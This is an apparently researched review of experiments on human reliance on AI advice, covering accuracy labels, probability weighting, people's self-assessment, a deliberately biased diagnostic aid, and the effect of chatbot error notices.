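Suppose an AI labeled 80% accurate recommends an investment that pays $100 if the AI is right and nothing if it is wrong. With g at 0.61, 0.8^g is 0.873 and 0.2^g is 0.375. Their sum is 1.247, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.437. Dividing 0.873 by 1.437 gives a weight of 0.61. For an AI labeled 20% accurate, the numerator is 0.375 and the weight is 0.26. Leaving aside any other feelings about risk, a person with this curve would pay up to $61 for the first investment, which is worth $80 on average, and up to $26 for the second, which is worth $20.

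| Stated accuracy | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when g = 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (*Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, 2022) applied probability weighting to software that offers suggestions or corrects what a user types. They report that people overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance, as the weighting curve would predict.

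A curve like this could explain some of the earlier results. It is fairly flat in the middle, so raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 70% adds only 0.06 to the weight, and those two labels had much the same effect in the speed-dating experiment. The curve fits less well near the top, where it is steeper. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.08, yet those two labels also had much the same effect.

The weighting curve does not explain why people judging hotel reviews relied more on an algorithm labelled 50% accurate than on one with no label. With g at 0.61, the curve predicts that people overweight only probabilities below about 34%. Any algorithm worth following on yes-or-no questions is right more than half the time, so the curve implies that people will always underweight its accuracy.

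This kind of misreading also can't explain by itself why people reject a better adviser, because the curve always rises and someone who applied it to both accuracies would still rank them correctly. For example, a person who is right 55% of the time would weight their own accuracy at 0.45 and a 75% algorithm's at 0.57, and should follow the algorithm. They would go wrong only if they discounted only the algorithm's figure or thought their own accuracy was much higher than 55%. When the alternative is a sure sum of money, the curve alone can change the choice, so it probably matters more for investments than for yes-or-no judgements.

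The formula also implies, oddly, that people would credit an algorithm with higher accuracy if its label stated its error rate rather than its accuracy. "Correct 80% of the time" and "incorrect 20% of the time" mean the same thing, but people who read the first label would act as if the algorithm were right 61% of the time. Those who read the second would overweight the 20% and act as if it were wrong 26% of the time and right 74% of the time. However, any mention of errors might put people off.

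Some evidence suggests that telling people about an algorithm's errors doesn't put them off algorithms in particular. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people generally followed advice more when it came from an algorithm than when identical advice came from a person. Telling them about the algorithm's errors as an overall figure did not reduce this preference, but presenting its performance in a more elaborate format did. The researchers think that format was harder to process.

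### A loan system with 75% accuracy

He and colleagues tested whether people follow good advice too little because they don't understand the accuracy figure. They asked 281 people from Prolific to approve or reject ten loan applications, using twelve facts about each, such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether there was a credit history. Participants decided on each application alone, then again after seeing the system's recommendation. They earned £1.50 plus ten pence for each correct decision.

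One group saw only the system's recommendation, a second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the same figure with a comparison. The comparison was to the punctuality of French trains, the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts or the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, all of which were roughly 75%. The system was right on seven of the ten cases, because exactly 75% was impossible with ten.

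| What people saw | People | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and "75%" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75%" and a comparison | 102 | 48% |
| No recommendation (an earlier pilot) | 20 | 43% |
| Copying the system every time | – | 70% |

Neither the figure nor the comparison made a significant difference to reliance. He and colleagues report the rates by people's confidence with numbers (high, medium or low), but not for each group. Averaging these gives an agreement rate of about 70%, with people switching in about 42% of disagreements.

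People switched to the system's answer far too rarely. The published error counts imply that the system's three mistakes fell on different applications for different people, so its mistakes were probably unrelated to the mistakes people made. If people's first answers were as poor as in the pilot, the system was right in about three-quarters of disagreements. People's final answers were right in only about 42% of them.

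It is not surprising that the 75% label had little effect, since a 70% label also had little effect in the speed-dating experiments. He and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate figure because a label of 90% or 95% would have made the bonus seem almost certain. But if people already expected about that accuracy, as they did in the game-show experiment, they could have understood the label perfectly and had no reason to change what they did.

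The comparisons are therefore more informative. People who were familiar with the subject of the comparison found it more useful and said they understood the system better, but they didn't rely on the system more. Numeracy made no significant difference either. If people were struggling to understand the percentage, those comfortable with numbers should have used the advice better, but their joint accuracy was 50%, compared with 55% among those least comfortable with numbers. He and colleagues conclude that poor understanding of the figure is not the problem.

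This is reasonable but not decisive evidence against misreading. He and colleagues did not objectively test understanding, and they measured numeracy by asking people how good they were with numbers. Comparisons can also cause problems. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong, so took the comparison as a reason to distrust the system. Several did not know how punctual French trains are. Of the 102 people who saw a comparison, 57 commented on it negatively, and 14 of these said the percentage was enough by itself.

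It is harder to explain why the people with comparisons did worse than the others. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons made them more aware that the system could be wrong, so relying on it felt riskier. But the system was right in about three-quarters of disagreements, so the switch rate would have had to fall by about 26 percentage points to lower accuracy by seven points. A fall that large should have been easy to detect in groups of about 100, and He and colleagues found no significant fall. Something else, such as worse first answers in that group, must have contributed.

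A second experiment with 248 people tested whether the choice of comparison mattered. Each person judged twelve difficult applications, four with each comparison, and the system was right on exactly three of every four. People were far more familiar with the weather forecast and the vaccine than with French trains, and they trusted the vaccine most, but they relied on the system about as much and were about as accurate with all three. Everyone saw a comparison every time, so the experiment could not test whether comparisons work better or worse than a bare percentage.

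### How good do people think they are?

He and colleagues favor the explanation that people overrated their ability to judge loans. This fits the pilot, in which people did worse than a coin toss, since few would guess they were that inaccurate. The researchers had deliberately included some misleading cases, and people got only 20% of the difficult ones right. But neither experiment asked participants how accurate they thought they were, so overconfidence is an inference.

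Participants in the game-show experiment greatly overrated their own guesses when asked. In experiments by Green and Chen on loans and bail, cited by He and colleagues, people also could not judge their own accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations of the AI's advice made people more confident but no more accurate.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found a sign that people treat their own judgement as a special case. Participants generally preferred an algorithm's estimate to another person's, but this preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. It was also weaker among people who made forecasts for a living, who lost accuracy because they took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did. Doctors have behaved similarly. Liang and colleagues describe a study by Ridderikhoff and van Herk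 in which a computer produced the right diagnosis in 96% of cases from information the doctors had entered. Most doctors rarely changed their own conclusion, even when the right diagnosis was at the top of the computer's list.

Neither result proves overconfidence. Doctors may stick to their own diagnosis because patients think less of doctors who use computer aids, a finding Liang and colleagues mention. A more direct test is to correct people's view of their own skill and see whether they then take more advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, did this with a tutorial. People who had overestimated themselves had been relying on the AI too little, and the tutorial reduced this under-reliance. But it led some people who had underestimated themselves to overestimate their performance or avoid the AI, and they used its advice less well. Trust ratings didn't change.

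People can overrate or underrate themselves, so telling everyone that they are worse than they think would harm some of them. Each person needs to be told their own accuracy.

### Stock forecasts with one number or two

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, tested almost exactly this. They showed 288 students at Osaka University twelve-month share price charts, without naming the companies, and asked them to forecast each price 30 days later. The students then saw an algorithm's forecast before making their final one. They could earn up to 1,200 yen for accuracy on one randomly chosen chart.

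The label gave the algorithm's average error as a percentage of the true price. Half the students had a good algorithm (4.9% average error) and half had a bad one (18.4%). Some went straight to the main task. Others first practised on ten charts, with an average error of about 8%, and then learned either their own average error or both their own and the algorithm's.

Every student did two versions of the main task. In one they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, and in the other they could enter any number. Tse and colleagues measured reliance by how far students moved towards the algorithm's forecast, from 0 (keeping their own) to 1 (adopting the algorithm's).

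| What people knew | Good algorithm, choose one | Good algorithm, any number | Bad algorithm, choose one | Bad algorithm, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's stated error | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Also their own error in practice | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Also both errors in practice | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

When students knew only the algorithm's error and could enter any number, they moved about halfway towards its forecast, whether the algorithm missed by 4.9% or 18.4%. When they also knew their own error, they moved more than twice as far towards the more accurate algorithm as towards the less accurate one.

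Students who hadn't practised did not overrate themselves. They thought they were slightly less accurate than the algorithm, even when they had the bad one, although people who practised were more than twice as accurate as its label said it was. After practice, students with the bad algorithm correctly rated themselves as better. Perhaps forecasting share prices sounds like a job for a computer, whereas most people feel able to judge a loan application or spot a liar.

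This could also explain what Tse and colleagues regard as aversion to algorithms. Students relied less on the good algorithm after practice, even though they had just learned that it was better than they were. When they had to choose one forecast, reliance fell from 0.62 to 0.48. If they had expected to forecast very badly and found that they missed by only 8%, it was reasonable for them to feel more confident, but not to prefer their own forecast half the time.

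Students who knew both their own error and the bad algorithm's were harmed less by its advice, but they still would have done better without it. Choosing between their own forecast and the algorithm's raised average error from 8.2% to 10.3% among students who had no practice, from 6.6% to 7.8% among those who knew their own error, and from 7.1% to 8.0% among those who had seen both errors in practice.

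When people can enter any number, moving partway towards a worse forecast can be sensible, because two forecasts often miss in different directions and their errors partly cancel. If the errors were unrelated and neither forecaster tended to go too high or too low, the best weight would be roughly 0.16 for the bad algorithm and 0.74 for the good one. Students who knew their own error gave them 0.17 and 0.44, so by this calculation they gave the bad algorithm about the right weight and the good one too little. But the bad algorithm made their forecasts worse in this version too, so perhaps it did tend to forecast too high or too low. Students who had to choose one forecast couldn't benefit from combining the two, yet they still picked the bad algorithm's about a fifth of the time.

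These results may not apply to an ordinary accuracy label, for two reasons. First, practice gave students experience as well as a score, and no group practised without learning its score, so the score may not explain the whole effect. Second, an average error in a share price is especially hard to judge on its own. Someone who reads that an algorithm is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions can at least compare that with a coin toss, but few people know whether an average error of 18.4% is good or bad for a monthly price forecast.

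The students who saw both their own error and the algorithm's in practice also saw a short track record that conflicted with the stated figure, as in the speed-dating experiments. The bad algorithm missed by only 10.1% on the practice charts, much less than its label of 18.4%. These students chose its forecast 28% of the time, compared with 20% for those who knew only their own error.

### Easy images and hard images

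A person's overall score can also hide large differences between cases. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, students were much better than the 70% accurate aid on easy images and much worse on hard ones, so neither always copying it nor always ignoring it was the best policy.

In the first experiment, the advice appeared automatically. In one version, 55 students sorted mammograms into cancerous and normal, and in the other, 32 students judged which way dots were moving. On the easy images, students were right 89% of the time with the mammograms and 92% with the dots, so they must have overruled the aid on most of its mistakes. On the hard ones, the advice raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points with the mammograms and 4 with the dots, but only to about 60%, compared with the aid's 70%.

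These students had practised only on easy images, with feedback after each one, so they might not have realised how badly they were doing on the hard ones. In the second experiment, where students got advice only if they asked for it, practice on hard displays led to more requests on those displays but not on easy ones, as one would expect if learning about their weakness made students more willing to take advice where they needed it.

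Summaries of their scores had a less consistent effect. Among students who had practised on hard displays, those who got summaries after each block requested advice on 27% of all displays, against 21% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who got summaries requested advice less often, 15% against 24%. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used their scores to track their own improvement, not to compare themselves with the aid.

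In the third experiment, 65 students saw their own accuracy and the aid's accuracy on easy and hard displays after each block. Students who got no further hint requested advice on 47% of hard displays and 11% of easy ones. The others also read that the best strategy was to use the aid on every hard display, and after each block they saw how much they would have gained or lost by doing so. They requested advice on 56% of hard displays and 17% of easy ones, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

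Requests on hard displays were therefore somewhat more common than in the second experiment. The whole increase can't be attributed to the two scores, because the researchers had also changed the payments. Students now earned a bonus of three Australian dollars for getting more than 65% of the hard displays right in at least two of the six blocks. The researchers chose this target because students had rarely reached it without the aid. Every group in the third experiment received the aid's score, so the effect of that score remains unmeasured.

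When students requested advice on a hard display, they followed it at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong. Most of their remaining loss therefore came from not asking for advice. Students who asked more often were right more often on the hard displays (a correlation of 0.75).

Both explanations for ignoring good advice are weak here. The students knew the aid's accuracy, and those in the third experiment saw after every block that they did worse than the aid on hard displays. Some told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the aid and saw using it as a crutch. Others may have wanted to improve with practice, or to avoid the one-second wait for each recommendation. An accuracy label can do little about these motives, and some of them are sensible outside a laboratory, since a trainee radiologist who always deferred to the computer might never learn to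 read a scan.

The stated figure may still have helped. Some students saw the aid make several early mistakes on displays where the right answer was obvious, but they did not abandon it. Liang and colleagues think this is because the label had prepared them for errors. This is only an interpretation, since every student saw the label.

### Adding the user's own accuracy to the label

These results suggest that an accuracy label would often work better if it gave both the system's accuracy and the user's, for example "This system is right on 75% of applications. You were right on 52% of your last hundred." Users would then not have to guess their own accuracy. The best evidence is from the stock forecasts, where the algorithm's stated error had little effect on how much people relied on it until they learned their own error.

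Designers can't replace a person's measured accuracy by asking them to think about their own ability. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people's decisions and found that having them reflect on their confidence did not significantly change how well they relied on the AI. Displaying the AI's confidence increased their reliance, and having the AI ask them questions made them better at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The researchers think people struggled to relate their own confidence to the AI's accuracy, which is not surprising if they had never seen their own results. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) argues that designers have too often treated self-confidence as fixed, when changing it could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

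A user's own accuracy is harder to measure than the algorithm's. A developer can measure the algorithm once, but each user needs a separate score, and someone has to know the right answers. In lending, the bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out about the people it turned down. An employer could test staff on old cases with known outcomes, but these might differ from the cases they handle now.

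A short test would also be unreliable. Someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. If the algorithm is labeled 70% accurate, a guesser who scores that well would wrongly conclude that they were as good as the algorithm. A test of a hundred cases would make this mistake very unlikely, but that is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with one decision.

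Separate scores for easy and hard cases would be even more useful, since they could help people see where to defer. But this would replace one number with four, and experiments by You and colleagues suggest that people may take less advice when the information about its quality is elaborate. It would also require a way to recognise hard cases before anyone knows the answer. Liang and colleagues' students could see immediately that a display was hard, but a loan officer looking at a misleading application may feel sure of the wrong answer.

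## Classification with a faulty aid: a warning that helps but does not undo the harm

In three experiments by Vicente and Matute, participants could check the aid's advice by looking at the picture on the screen, whereas people judging loans or share prices had no sure way to check the advice they got. Most participants could do the task almost perfectly without help. Many copied the aid's mistakes anyway, and some kept making the same mistakes after the researchers switched the aid off. A warning reduced this copying, though not in every comparison, and people who were warned about the aid still made more errors than people who had no aid.

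Lucía Vicente works at the University of La Rioja and Helena Matute at the University of Deusto, both in Spain. Their paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, appeared in the journal *Cognitive Research: Principles and Implications* in April 2026.

### An aid that always fails on the same mix

Participants imagined they were doctors looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a square of dark pink and light yellow cells. Some participants were told that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the rest were told that it was positive if most were light. The samples ranged from 80% dark to 20% dark, and those closest to an even split were 60% or 40% dark.

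After some practice, participants sorted 60 samples with the aid's verdict, "positive" or "negative", above each picture. They gave only one answer per sample, so there is no switch rate. The researchers had scripted the aid's verdicts to be right on five of the six mixes and wrong every time on the sixth, which made it 83% accurate. The sixth mix was 40% dark in the first experiment and 60% dark in the other two. The researchers kept it out of the first ten samples so that people would not lose trust in the aid at the start.

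Vicente and Matute call this kind of systematic error a bias, with no moral meaning. To test whether people had acquired it, they told everyone the aid was disconnected and had them sort 25 more samples alone. Someone who still misclassifies the sixth mix without the aid has probably learned the mistake. Five of the 25 samples were half dark and half light, so they had no right answer. The researchers counted how often people classified these in the direction of the aid's mistakes, as a sign that the bias had spread.

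Vicente and Matute (2023) had already found this effect in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using the same task without warnings. In one experiment, people who started with the aid got 37% of the sixth mix wrong, and then 33% when they worked alone. Those who started alone got only 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once they had the aid. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) also found the effect in a study of 86 medical students. Those who used the aid made more of its errors than a control group, both with it and afterwards. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that on other tasks, such as judging motion, people's judgements also became more biased as they kept working with a biased AI, and that they underestimated its influence.

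This table gives the main results of the 2026 experiments. The last column is calculated from the published error rates for each mix.

| Experiment | What people read | People | Errors on the sixth mix, with the aid | Errors on the sixth mix, afterwards | Right answers, first 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 52 | 20% | 13% | 95.7% |
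| 1 | 20% wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% | 96.5% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% | 94.1% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% | 95.9% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% | 93.5% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% | 93.7% |
| 3 | General warning, but no aid at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% | 96.8% |

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

The first experiment involved 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct, both rounded from the true figures. A third group read only that the aid offered recommendations to help doctors.

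The students who read "20% wrong" copied the fewest errors, and those who saw no figure copied the most. The gap emerged over time, as copying increased from the first five samples of the sixth mix to the second five in the group with no figure but stayed fairly steady in the other two groups. In the second five, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure (p = 0.022), but the "80% correct" group did not (p = 0.262).

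Vicente and Matute conclude from this that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, and they recommend highlighting a model's error rate. The experiment was well designed to test that, since the two messages carried the same information and everything else was the same. But the messages did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.997). One message can differ significantly from a third group while the other does not, even if the two messages do not differ reliably from each other.

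The statistical test was also strict, because it corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons across groups and stages. Without that correction, the comparison between "80% correct" and no figure would have had a p-value of about 0.015, so the accuracy figure may well have reduced copying too. The two messages would still not have differed significantly (p ≈ 0.42).

The wording may still matter. Over all ten samples, the two groups differed by seven percentage points, with a margin of error from about 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 in favour of "20% wrong". The researchers would have needed about 300 people in each group to detect a true seven-point difference reliably. Earlier experiments they cite had conflicting results. Lacson and colleagues found that the choice between "80% correct" and "20% incorrect" influenced how people used a diagnostic aid. Kim and Song found that people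 accepted an AI's suggestions less when they saw either version than when they saw no figure, with no difference between the two versions.

It is also unclear why an error rate would work better. At the end of the session, students estimated how often the aid had been wrong. The average estimate was 27% among those who had read "20% wrong" and 35% among those who had read "80% correct". The accuracy figure may therefore have left people with a lower opinion of the aid. However, some may have given the percentage correct by mistake, which would explain why that group's answers varied much more. If "20% wrong" did reduce copying, it probably did so by making people look harder at the samples, not by lowering their estimate of the aid's accuracy.

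The evidence is weaker that either figure prevented students from acquiring the bias. After the aid was removed, error rates were in the predicted order, at 7%, 13% and 19%, but no two groups differed significantly.

### A general warning, tested twice

The second experiment replaced the figure with a general warning, much like the notices on chatbots. All 198 participants, recruited through Prolific, read that AI diagnostic systems can help reduce human error. About half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations.

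People who read this warning made errors 17% of the time on the sixth mix with the aid and 14% afterwards, compared with 30% and 28% among those who did not read it (p = 0.005 across both phases). The warning didn't increase errors on the other mixes, where the aid was right, presumably because cautious people could check the aid by looking at the cells.

In the third experiment, another 243 people did the same task, and the warning made hardly any difference while the aid was on. Warned people got the sixth mix wrong 32% of the time, compared with 35% for unwarned people. Copying increased as the session went on, even among people who had read the warning.

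Afterwards, when everyone worked alone, the error rate was 15% in the warned group, 24% in the unwarned group, and 6% in the group that had never had an aid. Vicente and Matute stress that the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people without an aid (p = 0.485), whereas the unwarned group did (p = 0.001). They take this as evidence that the warning limited how much bias people acquired. But the warned group was about nine percentage points from each of the others, and did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so one could equally say that about half of the acquired bias remained.

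The two experiments are similar enough to combine. A rough average, giving more weight to the more precise result, suggests that the warning reduced errors on the sixth mix by about 9 points while the aid was on (margin of error 1 to 16) and by about 12 points afterwards (5 to 18). So the warning probably helps, and the evidence is somewhat stronger for the later, unaided decisions than for those made with the aid on.

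The warning did not stop the bias from spreading to the samples that were half dark and half light. In the second experiment, people classified these in the direction of the aid's mistakes 59% of the time with the warning and 66% without it, which is not a significant difference. In the first experiment, the rates were 45% for people told "20% wrong", 46% for those told "80% correct" and 54% for those given no figure, and these did not differ significantly either.

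### A warned aid or no aid

Researchers can test whether a warning works by comparing people who use an aid with a warning to people who use the same aid without one. To test whether people are better off with the aid and its warning, they also need a group with no aid. Even if a warning halved the number of copied errors, people would do better without the aid if it still caused more errors than it prevented.

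Only the third experiment included a group with no aid. This group read the same warning as the warned group, so the difference between the two comes from the aid. Over the 60 samples, people without the aid were right about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for both groups that had it. The aid alone was right 83% of the time, so the people who had it must have overruled most of its mistakes. They still fell short by the standard of Guo and colleagues, because people working alone did better than either the aid or the combination.

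The aid helped with samples that had 40% dark cells. The unassisted group got 13% of these wrong, perhaps because dark cells stand out and seem more numerous than they are. The aid was always right on these samples, and people who had it and had read the warning got only 5% wrong. But on the sixth mix, their error rate was 32%, compared with 4% for the unassisted group, a loss more than three times as large as the gain. For the aid with a warning to break even, errors on the sixth mix would have had to fall to about 13%. Even the more successful warning in the second experiment only reduced them to 17%.

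This outcome depends on how well people do the task without help. Vicente and Matute chose an easy task, so an aid could improve people's accuracy only slightly but could reduce it a lot. In the hotel review task, where people could only guess on their own, having an algorithm helped.

Vicente and Matute defend the easy task by arguing that organisations also introduce AI to process more cases, spare tired staff or cut costs. A hospital might accept three more errors per hundred samples if the work went much faster. The published results do not show whether the aid saved time, because they do not compare how long people took with and without it.

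### False positives and false negatives

Unexpectedly, students in the first experiment copied more errors when the aid's mistakes were false positives, which label a healthy patient as ill, than when they were false negatives, which miss the disease (p = 0.003). One explanation is that people may accept false positives more readily because they seem safer, since further tests would presumably correct them. But each type of error also came with its own colour rule, which might have caused the difference instead.

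In the second experiment, the researchers moved the aid's mistakes to the opposite mix, which swapped which colour rule went with each error type. If people tolerate false positives more, they should still have copied more of them. Among unwarned people, the error rate was 35% with false positives and 24% with false negatives, but among warned people it was 15% and 19%. Overall, the type of error had no significant effect (p = 0.269), and the warning did not work significantly better for one type than for the other (p = 0.111). There was no significant effect in the third experiment either, though it came close (p = 0.060).

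A small effect is still possible. The participants were lay people and the patients were invented. The researchers did not weight the two errors differently or ask participants which one they thought was worse. A doctor who has missed a real case may feel very differently about the two errors.

### Knowing the error rate but not where the errors are

Most people noticed that the aid was sometimes wrong. In the second experiment, 93% of the warned group and 82% of the unwarned group said so afterwards. Those who had noticed errors estimated the error rate at 24% and 21% on average, respectively, not far from the true 17%. In the first experiment, the students who saw no figure gave the most accurate estimate, 22%, but also copied the most of the aid's errors.

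An overall accuracy figure would therefore have added little to what many of these people worked out for themselves. It would also have described this aid poorly, because the aid was always right on five mixes and always wrong on the sixth. A more useful warning would identify where the aid fails, for instance on samples with a small majority of dark cells. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning. A developer would have to find the weakness before writing one, and a developer who could describe it that precisely might be able to fix it.

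People could look at the cells again once the warning had made them suspicious. This may be why the general warning changed some people's answers here, while the Wisconsin court's cautions left bail decisions unchanged, since nobody can tell from a defendant's profile whether that person will reoffend.

Mammograms are in between, because the evidence is in the picture but takes skill to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A warning to look again can help such readers only to the extent that they can see the mistake.

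## Chatbots: the notice that the assistant can make mistakes

Vicente and Matute's general warning could help because people were able to check the aid's answer against the cells on the screen. Chatbot companies show a similar warning to people who ask about almost anything, including subjects where they could not spot a mistake. The few experiments on such notices have found small effects or none.

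### The notices in late 2026

The standard notice in ChatGPT reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google's Gemini has a permanent footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it," according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. The notice's position on the screen varies. In the examples collected by the design firm TechMagic in its *AI patterns library*, Microsoft Copilot's notice appears below the box where people type, and the notice in Anthropic's Claude appears directly under the answer.

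The companies' help pages are more specific. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may invent quotations, studies and references, get dates and definitions wrong, and sound confident when it is wrong. It advises users to treat ChatGPT's answers as a first draft. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises users not to use Claude as their only source and to scrutinise anything it writes about high-stakes matters. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* cautions against relying on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. But users have to look for these pages, while the short notice is always in front of them.

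None of these notices or pages gives an error rate, but Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source* reports that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, was wrong about 10% of the time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI would keep advising people to double-check until its models were provably more reliable than human experts in every field.

"Can make mistakes" is equally true of an assistant that errs once in a thousand answers and one that errs in half of them, so it can't help people compare the assistant's accuracy with their own. But unlike a percentage, the notice includes an instruction to check the answer. Someone who checks and finds that the answer was right will still agree with the chatbot. A notice could therefore make people follow fewer wrong answers without making them follow fewer right ones, and an experiment that measured only the agreement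 rate could miss this benefit.

### Why one percentage would fit badly

The algorithms in the earlier experiments each did one job, such as predicting speed dates or judging loans. A chatbot takes questions on many subjects, and its accuracy depends on what people ask. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this versatility can make a chatbot seem competent at everything and hide its weaknesses in particular fields. A single high accuracy figure might strengthen that false impression. The paper also points out that an answer can be partly right, or a matter of opinion, so it is not always clear which answers an accuracy figure should count as correct.

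Accuracy also depends on how the user words the question. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) gives the example of two people who described the same life-threatening condition to a chatbot. The chatbot advised the person who called it "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to the emergency room. It advised the other, who did not use that phrase, to take aspirin and stay at home.

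A chatbot's accuracy when tested alone can therefore be far from the accuracy its users achieve. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle chatbots' false answers, describes a trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Three language models, working alone, identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their ordinary sources of information. A label of "95% accurate" would have been true of the models but would have greatly overstated how well their users did. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all older than today's assistants, so the gap may have changed.

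### Medical students and ChatGPT's own notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the actual ChatGPT notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, all written to include signs of two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. The next screen showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis the student had not chosen was correct. One group saw the notice displayed prominently with this advice and the other did not. The students could then change their answer.

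The notice made almost no difference. Students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The advice always contradicted the student's first answer, so these are also the rates of switching when the two disagreed. They are about half the rate for speed-dating participants who were given no accuracy figure.

Kıyak and colleagues think the notice had no effect because the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust. That is plausible, but students may also have rarely switched because the cases gave them good evidence for the first diagnosis, which was a reason to keep it whatever they thought of ChatGPT. Either way, a notice might have more effect on people who start out following the advice most of the time.

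The experiment also does not rule out a sizeable effect. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of switching in the two groups, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given a switch rate of 15.3% without the notice, that range corresponds to roughly 8% to 32% with it. The notice might therefore have halved or doubled the switch rate, so the evidence is too weak to support the word "fail" in the title.

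Some students may have paid attention to the notice. Among those who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned group (p = 0.059). Perhaps the notice made students think about the advice without changing whether they followed it. The experiment can't show whether more or less switching would have been better, because neither diagnosis was clearly right.

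### A disclaimer on law-school questions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment that tested 400 people, recruited through Prolific, on questions with right answers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. After each first answer, they read advice that GPT-4o had written in advance and then answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often, so the results do not reflect GPT-4o's real accuracy.

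One group saw only the advice. A second group saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the assistant might not know their full context. A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model was less certain of. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

The table gives results for the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

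| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% |
| Advice and disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

People who saw the advice alone followed it almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Highlighting and implied answers made people follow wrong advice less. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less, but those drops were not statistically significant. The disclaimer was the only intervention associated with people following wrong advice less and right advice more.

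Bo and colleagues summarise this with a ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. It was 1.17 without the disclaimer and 1.62 with it (p = 0.04). This is the best result in the literature for a notice of this kind, but it is fragile. The researchers made twelve such comparisons, testing each of three kinds of caution once on the LSAT questions and three times on the jars with different definitions of reliance. Only this one passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone will often produce one such result in twelve.

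The disclaimer also made no detectable difference to joint accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right before seeing the advice and 46.1% after. With five options, someone who rejects wrong advice often keeps a different wrong answer. By a rough calculation, the change in the table would have raised accuracy by only about four percentage points. Each group gave only about 200 answers, too few to detect a gain that small.

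On the jars, the disclaimer mainly reduced reliance in general, on good and bad estimates alike. People with the disclaimer adopted bad estimates almost completely in 21% of cases, compared with 32% for people without it (p = 0.02). They also adopted good estimates less often, in 39% of cases compared with 47%, though this difference could be due to chance. Across all groups, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it.

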